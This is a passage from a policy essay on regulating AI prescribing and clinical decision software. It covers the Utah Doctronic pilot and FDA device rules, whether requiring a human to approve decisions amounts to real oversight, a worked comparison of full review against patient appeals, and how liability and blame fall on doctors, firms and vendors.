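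A less convincing change in 2026 concerns software that gives a single recommendation, such as a particular antibiotic. The FDA will not enforce the device rules against this software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. But doctors should often question whether only one option is appropriate, and a single recommendation does little to prompt them to do so.

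Doctronic could try to use this exception during its first phase, when the software recommends a renewal and a doctor decides. But the FDA considers what software is intended to do, and the company intends this software to work without a doctor. The software also deals directly with patients, and the FDA treats software that advises patients as a device. None of the agency's examples covers prescription renewals. The closest is probably a program that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes, which is a device partly because its user is not a health professional.

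### State waivers and federal law

Utah suspended its rules on professional licences, scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. It cannot suspend federal law, but Utah and Doctronic argue that Utah doesn't need to, because states regulate the practice of medicine, which includes prescribing. Eric Bressman, the University of Pennsylvania physician who criticised the pilot's launch, counters in an article from Penn LDI, the university's health policy institute, that the system is a device under FDA guidance.

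Bressman has the better argument. A surgeon needs a state licence, but the surgeon's instruments must still meet federal rules, so regulating the practice of medicine doesn't exempt the tools. The state's position also weakens as doctors become less involved. State Senator Kirk Cullimore said in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* that the partnership supports the principle of "doctor, not device". That describes the first phase well, but in the last phase the software will issue most renewals before any doctor has seen them.

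Apart from its rules on devices, federal law also requires prescriptions to come from a licensed practitioner. According to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a bill in Congress would let AI qualify if state law authorises it to prescribe the drug. Bressman takes the bill as a sign that the law is at least unsettled until it passes. The bill is only weak evidence of this, since legislators sometimes propose a law just to remove doubt.

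The FDA had not commented publicly on the pilot when Bressman wrote. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In December 2025 a presidential order told federal agencies to look for state AI laws that conflict with national policy, but the order targets rules that burden AI companies, and a waiver eases that burden. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* suggests that the pilot may fit the federal government's approach, though later national standards could conflict with the pilot.

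The question also matters outside Utah, since Texas and Wyoming are waiving rules for AI too. Hooper Lundy expects similar disputes between state agencies in Arizona, Delaware and Texas (*Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*, 2026). If the FDA required Doctronic to seek clearance, the company would probably have to supply much of the safety evidence that the American College of Physicians asked for.

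In August 2026 the FDA announced a discussion paper asking for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The proposed framework takes into account how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this general approach. The approach is sensible because it would distinguish Doctronic's first phase from its last, and an acne cream from a blood thinner. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reported that the agency received hundreds of comments. Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

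### Is a required approval oversight?

Baum and Laux argue that someone who must click "approve" is part of the process, whereas an overseer watches it from outside and can correct it. The approver may also have reasons not to look too closely, such as a long queue. They conclude that a well-run system under Article 14 may protect people better than the human involvement that Article 22 appears to require.

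They are right that a law should not count merely clicking "approve" as protection. But part of their conclusion follows from how they define an overseer. An oncologist who reads every plan carefully and rejects the dangerous ones reduces the risk to patients, whatever the role is called. Baum and Laux accept that one person can both approve and oversee, and they treat the tension between the two roles as a problem for whoever designs the process.

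Ben Green, an American researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, has a more basic objection. He analysed 41 policy documents and concluded that they rely on people to oversee algorithms, which people have not been shown to do well. According to Sterz and colleagues, critics such as Green fear that oversight rules can legitimise flawed systems. Organisations can adopt doubtful software, and regulators can approve its use, because a human will supposedly catch its errors.

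Similarly, with Watson and the Utah pilot, the doctor's presence made it less urgent to show that the software was good. When Watson's recommendation to give bevacizumab to a bleeding patient became public, Memorial Sloan Kettering stressed the importance of leaving decisions to doctors. Utah refused to suspend its pilot, saying that the software was operating safely and citing the doctors' review and regular performance reports as evidence.

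One reply is to add layers of supervision. If the doctor who approves a treatment is also its only real-time overseer, Baum and Laux propose that someone independent review patterns across many cases, which helps catch errors that no single case reveals. Extra layers help less if they depend on the same information or if the people in each layer assume that another layer is paying attention. At Citigroup, automatic blocks removed more than half of the mistaken order at the start, but a trader and two monitoring teams failed to stop the rest for almost 14 minutes.

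Green proposes requiring evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do it. Testing doctors with planted errors would expose useless approvals. But in several of the trials with doctors, the software alone made fewer errors than the doctors who used it. A strict requirement for evidence would therefore sometimes favour the software over the doctor's approval, which supporters of human oversight may not expect.

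Even a poor human reviewer can be useful if patients choose which cases get reviewed. Take the machine that is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and the doctor who catches 60% of errors and overturns 3% of correct decisions. Suppose patients appeal against 40% of the wrong decisions and 2% of the correct ones.

| | Doctor reviews everything | Doctor reviews appeals only |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 1,000 | 39 |
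| Machine's errors among them | 50 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 30 | 12 |
| Errors added | 28.5 | 0.6 |
| Final errors | 48.5 | 38.6 |

The appeals produce better results with a twenty-fifth of the work, because about half of the appealed decisions are wrong. Patients have information that the software lacks, such as how they reacted to a drug last year. An appeal also gives them an explanation and a chance to be heard, which many people would value even if the decision stayed the same.

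A right to appeal only works if patients recognise a bad decision. They usually notice when an insurer refuses to pay for surgery. They are much less likely to appeal against the renewal of a drug they asked for, even if it is slowly damaging their kidneys. A right to appeal therefore suits coverage decisions better than prescription renewals.

### The doctor answers personally, the trading firm for its controls

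A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice generally has to show that the care fell below the professional standard and caused harm. The doctor can't escape responsibility just because software recommended the treatment. A hospital may be liable too, especially if it employs the doctor. Suing the software's maker is often harder. For drugs and devices, many American courts hold that a manufacturer that properly warned the doctor has met its duty to warn the patient.

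Contracts can shift even more of the risk. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group that supported suspending the Utah pilot, warned that some AI vendors reserve broad protections for themselves while clinicians remain liable, and that patients may struggle to get the records they need to find out who was responsible. The Utah arrangement includes malpractice cover for the AI's decisions, but Sheppard Mullin considers the law on responsibility unsettled. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes claims against AI vendors easier by explicitly treating software as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

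In trading, regulators mostly hold the firm responsible for its controls. A firm in the EU remains fully responsible even if it bought its algorithm from somebody else. When a Citigroup trader mistyped an order and clicked past the warnings, British regulators fined the bank. A firm can still dismiss a careless trader, and prosecutors can charge someone who manipulates the market on purpose.

The trading approach gives the party that can fix the system a reason to do so. Citigroup could set a hard block on the total, repair the price feed and reduce the number of pointless warnings, while the trader could only try to be more careful. A hospital similarly chooses the software and decides how many recommendations a doctor must review in a day. If only the doctor is held responsible for missed errors, the hospital has less reason to allow enough time for review. A doctor's personal responsibility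 is still worth keeping, because patients need someone who will refuse a dangerous treatment even when the hospital prefers a quick approval.

### Does the blame fall on the person with the least control?

The best-known account of misplaced blame is *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame, even if they had little control, and so protect the technology and the company behind it.

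A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 fits this description in part. A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road, while the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, and American accident investigators also blamed the company's poor safety practices. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation. Vasquez did have some control, since an attentive driver could probably have braked in time, but Uber had given one person a dull task that people are known to do badly.

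In the trading cases, by contrast, regulators penalised the firms, although Knight's technician and Citigroup's trader had both made mistakes. The law already required trading firms to have controls that work when a person fails, so blaming the technician or the trader would have been a weak defence.

Court rulings about doctors and AI are still scarce, so the evidence comes mostly from experiments with mock jurors. In one published in 2025, Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 people about a radiologist sued for missing an abnormality. When the abnormality was a brain bleed and no AI was used, 56% sided with the patient. This rose to 73% if an AI had found the bleed. If the AI had missed it too, the share was 50%, not significantly different from the case without AI.

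So the jurors were harsher on a doctor who had overlooked something the machine got right, rather than simply blaming the doctor for the machine's mistakes. That is defensible in a single case, but it gives doctors a reason to follow the machine whenever they are unsure. They would then overturn fewer correct recommendations but also catch fewer wrong ones. The experiment did not have jurors divide the blame between the radiologist and the software's maker, which would have tested Elish's idea more directly.

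In Utah's later phases, the pharmacist may be the person most exposed to unfair blame, as the pharmacist will often be the first professional to see a renewal but will usually lack the patient's latest test results. Good records would help show what each person could have known. Public Citizen wants clinics to keep the information the software used, its recommendation and the clinician's response. British regulators could trace Citigroup's error to a broken price feed and a click at 08:56 because the bank's systems had recorded what the trader saw and did.
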